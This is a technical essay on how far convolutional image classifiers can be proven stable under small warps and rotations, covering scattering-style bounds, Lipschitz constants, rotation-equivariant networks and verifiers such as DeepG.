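The theorem assumes, realistically, that the camera slightly blurs the scene before the first layer. A sharper picture needs more layers to reach a given final blur, so the bound slowly gets worse as sharpness increases. Mallat's bound does not depend on sharpness, because the wavelet structure makes it possible to control all frequencies at once.

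The paper's formula for $C_2$ gives about 5.0 for images. The paper states no value for $C_1$, but the expressions in its proof add up to about 9,000 for κ = 1. No rotation can move the features by more than 2‖x‖, because neither feature vector is longer than the image. With two layers, the theorem improves on this trivial limit only for rotations below about 0.004°. Much of the 9,000 comes from crude estimates of how fast a Gaussian decays, and Bietti and Mairal note that finer estimates are possible. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate requires a proven value.

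### Carrying the bound to the output

The features Φ in this theorem do not belong to any particular trained network. They form an infinite list that the architecture alone determines, and a trained network's score is a weighted sum of them. If ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector, which we can call the norm of the predictor, then

$$|f(x_\tau)-f(x)| \le \|f\|\cdot\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\| .$$

This separates what the designer chose from what training produced, but it works only for certain smooth activations. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink there, so it does not qualify. For ReLU networks Bietti and Mairal prove a second version, in which the product

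$$\|w\|\cdot\|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_n\|$$

takes the place of ‖f‖. Here w contains the weights of the final layer, and the spectral norm $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer k can lengthen a patch.

Bietti and Mairal acknowledge that ordinary training controls neither quantity well. A follow-up, *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), turned the theory into training penalties. One penalises large output changes found by searching over deformations. By the inequality above, a large change under a small deformation is evidence of a large ‖f‖, so each search gives a lower bound on the norm. Reducing that lower bound may well make a network more stable, but a certificate needs an upper bound on ‖f‖.

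The theory behind the penalty also assumes that pooling is a linear average matched to each layer's resolution, so the experiments used averages over 2×2 neighbourhoods. Many trained networks instead use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood and is not linear.

### Stability that comes from the image

There is a much shorter route to a deformation bound, and it needs no analysis of filters at all. If a network is nonexpansive, its features cannot move further than the image does:

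$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\| \le \|x_\tau - x\| .$$

The remaining step is to show that the warp changes the image only a little, which is true if the image is smooth. *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski and Bölcskei, 2015) uses this argument for images with no frequencies above a limit R. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) restates the result, which is that the features move by at most a constant times R‖τ‖‖x‖, provided that the gradient of τ stays below 1/4 for two-dimensional images. The bound holds for almost any choice of filters, activations and pooling, as long as the whole network is nonexpansive.

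Wiatowski and Bölcskei call their result a bound on deformation "sensitivity" rather than "stability" to distinguish it from Mallat's. Mallat's bound contains the derivatives of τ explicitly, whereas theirs only requires the gradient to be small. Their bound also gets worse as the frequency limit R grows, and they note that many natural images have sharp edges and therefore a very high frequency limit or none. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) gives a bound for images made of smooth regions with sharp curved boundaries, and this bound grows with the square root of the displacement. When a sharp edge moves sideways by t, a strip of width t changes by the full contrast, so the squared change is proportional to t and the change itself to √t. A shift of 0.01 pixel then counts as much as a shift of 0.1 pixel would for a smooth image.

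These theorems hold for trained networks, but they show little about what the networks contribute. The cartoon paper notes that its bound also holds for the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Bietti and Mairal make the same objection to Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound, which only shows that the features are no more sensitive to a warp than the image is. If the whole image shifts by three pixels, the output of a network with a wide final blur hardly changes, but the bound is large because the image itself has changed a great deal.

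*On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nicola and Trapasso, 2021) identifies where this kind of argument fails for images whose detail is no finer than some scale s. Every network with a finite Lipschitz constant is stable, regardless of architecture, when the displacement is much smaller than s, but even the scattering transform can be unstable when the displacement is much larger. For a sharp photograph, s is about a pixel, so the guarantee covers only displacements of a fraction of a pixel.

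In return for its weakness, the argument offers explicit constants. Getter and Trapasso quote the following inequality in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* for sufficiently small deformations:

$$\|x_\tau - x\| \le 2\,\|\tau\|\,\|\nabla x\| .$$

The bound can be derived by moving each sampling point in a straight line from u to u − τ(u). As the point moves, the brightness it samples changes at a rate of at most the displacement times the local gradient of the image. Adding up these changes over the image would give ‖τ‖‖∇x‖, except that the moving points may crowd together where the gradient is large. Getter and Trapasso's proof of a more general result shows that crowding multiplies the bound by at most 1/(1 − ‖∇τ‖). This factor is 2 at the largest permitted value, ‖∇τ‖ = 1/2, and very nearly 1 for a rotation of a degree or less.

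### Multiplying Lipschitz constants layer by layer

All of this requires a nonexpansive network, and most trained networks are not. A network with Lipschitz constant L moves its features by up to L‖x_τ − x‖, so a certificate needs a proven upper limit on L. Balan, Singh and Zou show how to calculate one. For each layer, add up the squared strengths of its filters at every frequency, and let $B_m$ be the largest total. Layer m then magnifies distances by at most $\sqrt{B_m}$. If the activations are nonexpansive, the whole network satisfies

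$$L \le \prod_m \sqrt{\max(1, B_m)} .$$

The 1 is there because the networks in this theory, like the scattering transform, may emit features at every layer. Treating a layer's filters as a group improves on following each path through the network separately. In a small three-layer example, the path-by-path method gave an upper limit of 98.3 on magnification, and the layerwise formula gave √2, or about 1.41. The largest magnification that Balan and colleagues found among a million random pairs of signals was 1.19.

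The filters in that example were chosen to occupy separate frequency bands. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) found that trained networks behave very differently. They analysed the convolutional layers of two classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, which has five, and the deeper GoogleNet.

| Magnification | AlexNet | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|
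| Upper limit from the product of layer constants | 2,510 | 9,670,000,000,000 |
| Largest found among a million pairs of images | 0.0073 | 0.048 |
| Largest found among pairs after removing the ReLUs | 0.091 | 1,100 |
| Largest found in tiny neighbourhoods of 500 images | 1.44 | – |

The product is so large partly because it combines every layer's worst case, and these may not occur together. Each layer magnifies one kind of input most, but the layer before it may never produce that input. ReLU and max pooling also tend to bring two signals closer together, but the product only uses the fact that they cannot push them farther apart. GoogleNet's third row shows how much the ReLUs matter.

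The last row comes from a local calculation. Very close to a given image, the same ReLUs stay on and each max-pooling window selects the same pixel, so the network is linear there and its largest magnification can be computed. Pairs of unrelated photographs give much lower figures because they are far apart, and the strongest magnification occurs only over very short distances in one direction.

Zou and colleagues think that AlexNet's true Lipschitz constant is close to 1.44. They may be right, but 1.44 is only a lower bound, because an image outside the 500 tested could give a larger value. Unless someone proves a better upper bound, a sound certificate has to use 2,510. Using 2,510 instead of 1.44 would by itself make the certified range about 1,700 times smaller.

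One solution is to constrain every layer during training so that no $B_m$ exceeds 1. The product is then at most 1, so the network is nonexpansive.

### Trying to certify one digit

We now have a nonexpansive classifier and an explicit inequality, so we can try to derive a certificate. The example needs two assumptions, neither based on measurement.

Suppose a 28×28 image shows a digit drawn as a white stroke on black, 3 pixels wide and 29 long. Along the stroke's outline, 64 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ by the full brightness range of 1. The squared differences add up to 64, so the gradient norm ‖∇x‖ is about √64 = 8.

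The second concerns the classifier. Suppose it is nonexpansive and its margin on this image is about 2.23. Then the gap between any two of its scores can change by at most √2 times the change in the image, so the label cannot change as long as the image changes by less than 2.23/√2 ≈ 1.58 in Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes).

The general inequality then guarantees the label if

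$$2\,\|\tau\|\cdot 8 < 1.58, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \|\tau\| < 0.1 \text{ pixel}.$$

The corners lie 19.8 pixels from the centre, so a rotation reaches this displacement at 0.1/19.8 radians, or about 0.3°. More careful versions of the argument do somewhat better:

| Argument | Displacement at the corner (pixels) | Certified rotation |
|---|---|---|
| General inequality with factor 2 | 0.10 | 0.3° |
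| Factor close to 1, valid for small rotations | 0.20 | 0.6° |
| Same count on the pixel grid | 0.14 | 0.4° |
| Actual displacement at each edge | 0.8 | 2.3° |

The third row accounts for the network receiving pixels rather than a continuous picture. Under bilinear interpolation, a pixel takes on some of the brightness of the neighbour its sampling point moves towards. If the sampling points of two adjacent pixels move towards each other, both pixels change by a fraction of the same brightness difference. Each squared difference may therefore count twice, which weakens the bound by a factor of √2.

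This correction is small only because the example defines the continuous picture by interpolating between the pixels. If the scene had perfectly sharp edges, ‖∇x‖ would be infinite and the inequality would give no guarantee. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) extends the two-step argument to sampled signals in general. It proves that the discrete network does not magnify distances too much, then bounds how far the deformation moves the sampled signal.

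The fourth row shows that much of the loss comes from using the largest displacement everywhere. A digit's ink is nearer the centre than the corners are, and an edge that slides along its own direction doesn't change the picture. If the edges lie about 7 pixels from the centre and point in all directions equally, the picture changes by roughly 8 × 7/√2 ≈ 40 per radian of rotation, and 1.58/40 radians is 2.3°. The factor of √2 for the pixel grid could bring this down to 1.6°. This approach needs a new calculation for every image and every type of transformation, which gives up the main attraction of a general theorem. Verifiers that follow the pixel curves themselves still certify far larger angles on similar digits.

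A classifier that tolerated twice the change, 3.16 instead of 1.58, would double every angle in the first three rows, raising the second to 1.1°. But the distance between images of different classes limits the radius, whatever the training method. If filling in ten pixels turns a 4 into a 9, the two pictures are √10 ≈ 3.2 apart. The balls of safe changes around them cannot overlap, so their radii average at most 1.6, and the assumed 1.58 is already close to the best possible for such pairs. Better training of Lipschitz-constrained networks can raise the share of images that reach a good radius, but it cannot extend this argument to rotations of 10° or 20°.

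The underlying difficulty is that this is the pixel-ball shortcut again, with Euclidean distance in place of the largest change to any one pixel.

### Does the sharper theorem do better?

Bietti and Mairal's bound avoids the pixel ball by using how patches and blurs interact with a warp. We can apply it to the same digit. The stroke covers 87 pixels, so ‖x‖ is √87 ≈ 9.3. Take a two-layer network with κ = 1 and all weight norms equal to 1, and suppose the label stays the same as long as the features move by less than 1.58.

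For a shift, the gradient of τ is zero and only the displacement term remains. The condition becomes

$$\frac{5.0}{\sigma_2}\,\|\tau\|\cdot 9.3 < 1.58,$$

which allows shifts up to 0.034 times the width of the last blur. If that blur is wider than about 6 pixels, the result beats the 0.2 pixel of the simple argument, and with a width of 12 pixels it is 0.4 pixel. So for shifts the theorem does capture something that the image-based argument misses. A 12-pixel blur on a 28-pixel picture also removes most information about where things are, though, and a classifier may then struggle to reach the assumed margin.

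For a rotation the gradient term takes over. A rotation by θ radians has a gradient of almost exactly θ, and with $C_1$ = 9,000 the condition is

$$9{,}000 \cdot 3 \cdot \theta \cdot 9.3 < 1.58 .$$

The certified rotation is less than 0.0004°, more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.6° from the argument that ignores the architecture. The theorem has the better mathematical form, but its constant is so large that it gives a weaker certificate. Even without the displacement term, $C_1$ would have to be about 6 to match 0.6°.

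A smaller constant would not remove all of the slack. Bietti and Mairal point out that their bound is a worst case over all images, and that a smooth image may be more stable than the bound implies. The predictions of a particular network may also be more stable, for example if its filters are smooth. The product of spectral norms adds the same kind of slack as it did for AlexNet. A certificate concerns one image and one network, but the theorem uses only the norm of the image, a few norms of the weights, and the sizes of patches and blurs.

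### What training does to deformation stability

If the proofs say so little about trained networks, measurement may say more. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured how much typical smooth deformations change a network's output. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible warp.) They drew random displacement fields whose horizontal part is

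$$\tau_1(u_1,u_2) = \sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u_1)\,\sin(j\pi u_2),$$

with coordinates running from 0 to 1 across the picture, and whose vertical part has the same form. The coefficients $C_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance T/(i² + j²). The number T sets the strength of the warp, and the cut-off c sets how fine its wrinkles can be. The sines are zero at the border, so the frame of the picture stays in place.

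Petrini and colleagues chose T so that points near the centre moved by about one pixel. With much smaller displacements, the results depended on the interpolation method.

A low response to deformations could simply mean that a network responds weakly to everything. They therefore compared it with the response to random noise η of the same overall size as the change that the deformations make to the image:

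$$R_f = \frac{\mathrm{median}\,\|f(x_\tau)-f(x)\|^2}{\mathrm{median}\,\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2} .$$

A network with $R_f = 1$ is as sensitive to smooth warps as to noise of the same size. If $R_f = 0.01$, a typical warp moves the output about a tenth as far as the noise does.

Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 for every modern architecture tested, on four image datasets including CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1. The drop depended only mildly on whether the training data included shifted, cropped and mirrored copies, but it did require enough data, beginning at around 1,000 training images on CIFAR10. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, also improved on CIFAR10, but only to about 0.6, and it stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested. Training increased $R_f$ in a network without convolutions.

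Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR10, the share of test images that a network misclassified followed

$$\text{test error} \approx 0.2\,\sqrt{R_f},$$

with a correlation of 0.97 between the two quantities. By this formula, a network with $R_f$ = 0.04 makes about 4% errors and one with $R_f$ = 0.01 about 2%. Stability to deformations on its own, without the comparison to noise, did not correlate strongly with accuracy. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, also reports that networks more invariant to deformations tend to perform better.

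These results suggest that Bietti and Mairal were right to look for deformation stability in good convolutional networks, but that architecture explains only part of it. Their theorem applies equally to untrained networks, and Petrini and colleagues observe that stability before training does not predict which architectures will succeed. Most of the useful stability appears during training, and patch sizes and products of norms do not measure it.

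However, $R_f$ cannot replace a bound. It is a ratio, so it also falls if a network becomes more sensitive to noise while its response to warps stays the same. It does not include the margin, so a low value does not show that any particular image keeps its label. Most importantly, it describes typical deformations, whereas a certificate has to cover the worst one. Engstrom and colleagues' grid test showed that accuracy can be much lower in the worst case than after one random transformation. A median places no limit on the larger half of the responses, which are the most likely to change the label.

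## Is a rotation a small deformation, and do rotation-symmetric networks remove the problem?

A rotation is a deformation field like any other, so the stability bounds apply to it. Turning a picture by θ about its centre fills each point u from the old point $R_\theta^{-1}u$, which gives

$$\tau(u) = u - R_\theta^{-1}u, \qquad \|\nabla\tau\| = 2\sin(\theta/2).$$

For a rotation, the gradient ∇τ of the displacement is the same at every point, the size of the displacement is ‖∇τ‖ times the distance from the centre, and the second derivatives are zero. The main theorems require ‖∇τ‖ ≤ 1/2, and a rotation reaches that limit at about 29°. No rotation folds the picture over itself, so this limit comes from the method of proof. Mallat notes that the theorems hold for any ‖∇τ‖ below 1. This extends the range to 60° but multiplies the constant C by $(1-\|\nabla\tau\|)^{-2}$, which is about 18 at 45°.

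The more pressing question is how large the bound is at small angles. In a 224×224-pixel image the corners lie 158 pixels from the centre. The logarithm in Mallat's deformation cost K contains the ratio ‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖, which for a rotation is just the image diagonal, 317 pixels, whatever the angle. Its value is therefore always about 5.8, and both terms of K grow in step:

| Rotation | Gradient ‖∇τ‖ | Displacement at the corner (pixels) | Displacement term, window R = 32 | Displacement term, R = 128 | Gradient term |
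|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.017 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5° | 0.087 | 13.8 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 0.174 | 27.6 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 20° | 0.347 | 55.0 | 1.72 | 0.43 | 2.00 |

These figures ignore how τ continues outside the frame. The two terms are equal when the averaging window is about 28 pixels wide. With any wider window, the gradient term is larger, as it was in Bietti and Mairal's bound.

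Mallat gives no value for C. The features of a picture and its rotated copy can never be more than 2‖x‖ apart, and even with C = 1, the bound for a two-layer scattering network with R = 32 exceeds that limit at about 3.6°. The bound is uninformative for larger rotations, so by this measure a rotation is a small deformation for a few degrees at most.

Looseness in the proof only partly explains this. The gradient does not separate turning from stretching, so a 5° rotation counts as much as an 8.7% stretch. But the features also change. Each one measures the strength of ripples in a particular direction, and rotating the picture moves that strength to the feature for another direction. A network can exploit this shift because it is orderly.

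### Filters at every position and every angle

Suppose a layer applies one filter w at every position u, as usual, and also at every angle η:

$$F(u,\eta) = \sigma\Big(\int x(v)\, w\big(R_\eta^{-1}(v-u)\big)\,dv\Big).$$

The output has three coordinates, two for position and one for angle. If the picture turns by θ, a change of variables in the integral gives the new features

$$F_\theta(u,\eta) = F\big(R_\theta^{-1}u,\; \eta-\theta\big).$$

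The positions turn with the picture, the angle coordinate shifts by θ, and nothing else happens. This is equivariance: transforming the input transforms the features in a matching, predictable way. Later layers preserve it if their filters extend over position and angle together and turn as a whole:

$$F_{k+1}(u,\eta) = \sigma\Big(\iint F_k(v,\eta')\, w_k\big(R_\eta^{-1}(v-u),\,\eta'-\eta\big)\,dv\,d\eta'\Big).$$

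At the end, the network takes the average or the largest value over all positions and angles. Neither turning the positions nor shifting the angles changes the result, so the output is exactly invariant.

A small example shows that such a network can still tell shapes apart. Pictures A and B each contain two short bars, one a fixed step beyond the other. In A, both bars point along the line between them. In B, the first bar points along that line and the second is perpendicular to it. Suppose the first layer outputs 1 where a bar lies along the filter's direction and 0 elsewhere. A second-layer filter adds the response at (u, η) to the response for angle η + 90° one step further in direction η, then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its largest output is 1 for B and 0 for A. If B is rotated by 30°, its bars lie at 30° and 120°, and the same filter at orientation 30° outputs 1.

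The order of operations matters because A and B would both have produced two identical spots if the network had discarded the angles straight after the first layer. *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (2014) illustrates the general problem with shifts. If a method computes a shift-invariant summary of each row of an image separately, sliding the rows against one another leaves every summary the same, so the method can't distinguish a vertical line from a scatter of dots. Treating positions and angles separately can confuse very different images in the same way, so the paper builds its features on both jointly. Mallat's rotation-invariant scattering works first along position and then along angle. It is nonexpansive, and as the window grows it becomes invariant to every shift and rotation.

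### Pooling over angle once, at the end

Exact invariance to rotation alone is easy to achieve. Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks*, point out that a single layer is enough for any one-parameter family of transformations, such as rotations about a fixed point. For shifts, their construction gives the Fourier modulus, which is unstable under slight stretching. Real images vary in many more ways than rotation, so the features must also be stable when an image rotates and warps slightly at the same time.

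Bietti and Mairal show how to get both stability to local warps and invariance to rotation. The intermediate layers of their network pool over position only, which provides the stability, and the network needs to pool over the whole group of shifts and rotations only at the last layer. For a picture that turns by any angle θ and then warps by τ, they state that the features, once averaged over angle, change by no more than their earlier bound for τ alone, however large θ is. This statement needs correcting, because the averaged features still form a map of positions that turns with the picture. The bound holds only after turning the map back, or for an output that also averages over all positions.

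A fully rotation-invariant network cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Pooling over a limited window of angles avoids this, but the size of the rotation then matters again because, as Bruna and colleagues explain, such pooling suppresses only transformations much smaller than the window.

For tasks that allow full invariance, certification would be trivial under the continuous theory. The margin would be the same at every angle, so evaluating the network once on the upright image would certify all 360°.

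### What the pixel grid allows

Only rotations by multiples of 90° map a square grid onto itself. *REViT* (2026), which describes a transformer built to respect rotations and reflections, compares a quarter turn with a 45° turn. A quarter turn rearranges the pixels without changing their values. After a 45° turn, the pixels fall between grid points, so software has to interpolate, and the resulting errors accumulate even in a network that is equivariant in theory.

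Even for quarter turns, a network can fail to be equivariant. A layer that keeps every second pixel of an eight-pixel row keeps pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6, but a half turn moves these to positions 7, 5, 3 and 1, which the layer discards. *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026) lists the conditions under which its object detector is exactly equivariant to quarter turns in exact arithmetic: the grids and windows match the rotation, all values are finite, a step that selects one winner never meets a tie, and a vector that determines the object's angle is not zero. The claim does not cover the final steps, which decode the boxes and remove duplicates. For other angles, the paper offers a test in 1° steps.

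A computer can also apply a filter at only finitely many angles. With t equally spaced orientations, a rotation can be up to 180/t degrees from the nearest one, and the remaining rotation still counts as an ordinary deformation. For t = 4, the remainder can reach 45°, which exceeds the basic limit of the theorems. For t = 16, it is at most 11.25°, where the gradient is 0.20. Neither choice directly helps with a camera that tilts by up to 2°, because the only built-in orientation in that range is 0°.

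Some theorems address the combined error. *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) bounds the equivariance error of a whole network at any angle, and the bound shrinks as the pixels get finer and the number of orientations grows. *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration* (2025) notes that real systems cannot reach the limit in which the error disappears. *PDO-eConvs* (2020) proves that, for smooth images and the built-in angles, a layer's error is of order h² in the pixel spacing h, so halving the spacing roughly quarters the error once h is small enough. A certificate needs a numerical bound, which this rate does not provide. *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) reports that such an asymptotic bound does not lead to a particularly low error in practice. The error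 also depends on the interpolation method. In *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025), refining the angular grid reduces one part of the error proportionally under linear interpolation, but not at all if the software copies the nearest value.

Finally, a 5° rotation pushes about 4% of a square image out of the frame, and padding fills the gaps. A rotation-symmetric network cannot restore the lost content because it is no longer in the input.

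### Measuring the error that remains

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the loss directly on 256 handwritten digits. They used a steerable network, whose features follow a known rule when the input rotates, and compared the features of each rotated digit with those the rule predicts. The error was zero at a quarter turn and 13.4% of the length of the feature vector at 114.6°. Discarding some of the feature map's pixels raised that error to 21.7%, but blurring the map first reduced it to 15.3%.

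In the earlier worked example, the digit's image had length 9.3, and its label was safe as long as the features moved by less than 1.58, or 17% of that length. If the features had the same length as the image, an error of 13.4% would leave the label safe, but one of 21.7% might not. But these errors were measured at one angle on a sample of images, so even the smaller one doesn't prove that this digit's label is safe.

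Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, did not detect the damage. It measures whether the same images resemble each other in two sets of features, with 1 being a perfect match. CKA stayed near 0.999 in all three conditions at 114.6° because interpolation changes every feature slightly but leaves the pattern of resemblances almost intact. It does detect the gaps between built-in orientations. When Schlesinger and colleagues swept through the full circle in half-degree steps, CKA's shortfall from 1 peaked at 0.04 for a network with 16 orientations and at 0.51 for one with a single orientation. Anyone who reports a near-perfect CKA as evidence of rotation symmetry may therefore be overlooking an error large enough to change labels.

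The pixel grid also affects accuracy. *Harmformer* (2024) presents a transformer designed for continuous rotation symmetry, trains it on upright images and tests it on rotated ones. The transformer's accuracy peaks at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, where the test images need no interpolation and are as sharp as the training images.

### Attacks on rotation-equivariant networks

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) is an early test of whether built-in symmetry protects a network against an adversary. It covers three designs: G-CNNs, which are equivariant to quarter turns and reflections; H-Nets, which are equivariant to rotations by any angle; and oriented response networks (ORNs), whose filters rotate during the convolution. The attacks rotated images by up to 10° in 1° steps and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. A separate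 attack searched for smooth local warps. The table gives the average share of attacks that fooled each network, among images it had originally classified correctly.

| Attack success (%) | Rotation | Rotation and shift | Local warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 1.2 | 6.2 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 0.9 | 3.4 | 80.1 |
| MNIST, H-Net | 4.8 | 20.5 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary network | 77.9 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
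| CIFAR10, G-CNN | 52.1 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 6.5 | 6.8 | – |
| ImageNet, ORN | 5.4 | 5.7 | – |

Dumont and colleagues conclude that equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable, and most of their results support this. But more rotation symmetry did not consistently mean less vulnerability. On MNIST, the H-Net, the only design with continuous rotation symmetry in theory, was four times as vulnerable to rotation as the ordinary network. The G-CNN improved most, but its exact rotation symmetry covers only quarter turns, and no attack rotated an image by more than 10°. Its vulnerability to pure shifts on CIFAR10 also fell from 88.8% to 66.5%, which rotation symmetry does not explain. Sharing filters across orientations may simply have produced better features, since the G-CNN also made fewer errors on unmodified images.

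The CIFAR10 figures may be unreliable. In the grid test by Engstrom and colleagues, a standard classifier kept 60.9% accuracy after one random transformation, with rotations of up to 30°. In the test by Dumont and colleagues, the average attack succeeded 88.4% of the time, even though it came from a narrower range. Dumont and colleagues also found that most attacks on the ordinary network failed for every bird image. They suggest that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds, but a network that labels most altered pictures "bird" would produce the same result.

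### What a certificate can take from the symmetry

One firm use of exact symmetry is to extend a certificate to other angles. If a network's output is unchanged by quarter turns of the pixel grid, a certificate for rotations from −2° to 2° also covers 88° to 92°, 178° to 182° and 268° to 272°. This is because rotating an image by 91° gives the same result as rotating it by 1° and then making a quarter turn, which only rearranges the pixels. The original certificate still needs to be proved by other means.

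Adding more orientations does not solve this problem. The general argument certified the example digit for rotations of up to 0.6° either way, so a network would need 300 built-in orientations to bring every angle within 0.6° of one. The pixel grid would still break the symmetry at 296 of them, and the asymptotic theorems do not quantify by how much.

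## How can a verifier check every rotation angle in a range?

A verifier that examines one image and one trained network can use far more information than a stability theorem does. It has every pixel value and every weight, and a rotation has only one free parameter, the angle θ. It can compute the rotated image for any single angle, but a range such as −2° to 2° contains infinitely many angles, so it has to handle whole intervals of angles at once.

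The usual solution has two stages. The program first encloses each pixel curve between simple functions that hold over the whole interval. It then passes these enclosures through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower limit on the margin. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), introduced DeepG, the system from which several later methods derive. For each pixel curve p(θ), DeepG computes a linear relaxation, a pair of lines with

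$$\underline{a}\,\theta + \underline{b} \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,\theta + \overline{b}$$

for every θ in the interval.

Using lines to bound each pixel's brightness as the angle changes preserves the connection between pixels. Storing only a lowest and highest value for each pixel is simpler but loses that connection. Suppose that over one degree a pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 while its neighbour darkens steadily from 0.8 to 0.6. A filter that adds them always outputs 1. With only the two ranges, the verifier has to allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.2. With lines, the slopes cancel and the verifier gets exactly 1.

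### Fitting and correcting the lines

DeepG starts by calculating the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_P$. For the lower line it solves the problem

$$\min_{a,b}\;\frac1P\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(p(\theta_k)-a\theta_k-b\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\theta_k+b\le p(\theta_k)\ \text{for all } k,$$

which finds the line that lies below every sample with the smallest average gap. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The upper line works the same way.

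Balunović and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit rotated by angles between 0° and 45°. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best lower line is 1.07 − 0.90θ, which passes through the first and last samples and below the other three. The line may still rise above the pixel's true value between samples, or in the last five degrees of the range, where there is no sample.

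The second step limits how far the line can rise above the curve. Let v(θ) be the height of the line minus the height of the curve. If v has Lipschitz constant L on an interval with centre c and width w, then no angle is more than w/2 from the centre, so

$$v(\theta) \le v(c) + \tfrac{L w}{2}.$$

DeepG calculates this limit for each interval, splits the interval with the highest limit into smaller ones, and repeats. It stops when the highest remaining limit is within a tolerance ε of the largest violation found so far. In the example, the calculated violation is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02. Lowering the line by their sum gives 0.97 − 0.90θ, which lies below the curve at every angle from 0° to 45°.

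The Lipschitz constant has to be a proven upper limit, because an underestimate would make the correction too small. DeepG finds it by applying interval arithmetic to the formula for the derivative. The pixel curve has no derivative at its bends, but Batten and colleagues prove that the largest slope over the remaining angles is enough. The method therefore remains valid despite the bends, which can make a linear approximation around the untouched image fail.

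Balunović and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the average gap approaches that of the best possible line, to within the tolerance and with high probability. In practice, they could certify nearly as many images with a modest number of samples as with a large one. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, they certified 96.5% of images using 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and computing the lines took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance a thousand times smaller, they certified 98.2% but needed 46 seconds.

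### The correction for one pixel

A pixel 10 places from the centre shows how large these corrections are. Turning the picture by one degree moves the pixel's sampling point by 10 × π/180, or about 0.175 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the bilinearly interpolated value changes by at most 1 per pixel horizontally or vertically, and so by at most √2 per pixel in any direction. The pixel's value therefore changes by at most 0.175 × √2 ≈ 0.25 per degree.

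Suppose the program divides a one-degree interval into N equal parts and calculates the value at the middle of each. Every angle is within 1/(2N) degrees of a checked one, so the value can differ from the nearest checked value by at most

$$\frac{0.25}{2N} = \frac{0.125}{N}.$$

With one subdivision, the program has to shift the line by 0.125 for safety, which is about 32 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. The shift falls to 0.0005 with 250 subdivisions, about an eighth of a grey level.

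These figures use only the slope of the pixel curve. The program checks the residual, which is the gap between the curve and the line, so the line's slope also contributes to the Lipschitz constant. The fitted line can always be chosen to join two samples, so its slope is also at most 0.25 per degree. In the worst case the constant is 0.5 and the shift doubles, to 0.25 with one subdivision or 0.001 with 250. If the line is above the curve at any of the checked angles, the program also has to lower it by that amount.

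Pixels further from the centre move faster as the image rotates. In tests on handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues used a constant of 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree, the largest value they observed for any pixel. They used 247 subdivisions to keep the safety shift for a one-degree interval to about 0.001.

### From pixel lines to a label

The second stage uses a linear-relaxation verifier originally built for pixel noise, such as DeepPoly or CROWN. To bound a convolution's weighted sum from below, the verifier uses the lower line of each pixel with a positive weight and the upper line of each pixel with a negative weight. This step adds no approximation.

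A ReLU causes no difficulty if its input is always positive or always negative over the interval, because it is then linear. If the input z can range from −1 to 3, the verifier has to enclose the bent function between two lines. The tightest upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, although the true output is 0. The next layer combines many such errors, so the limits generally get looser in deeper networks.

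Finally, the verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each rival's, and it certifies the interval of angles if every bound is positive.

For wide ranges, the limits are usually too loose to prove anything, so the program splits the range. Covering −30° to 30° in one-degree intervals takes 60 proofs, and the certificate is valid only if all 60 succeed. Input splitting makes the lines fit the pixel curves more closely and leaves fewer ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign. Halving an interval reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter where a pixel curve is smooth and to about half at a bend. But the number of proofs multiplies when there are several parameters. For shifts of up to one pixel either way, both horizontally and vertically, Cohen and colleagues used steps of 0.2 pixel, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 boxes.

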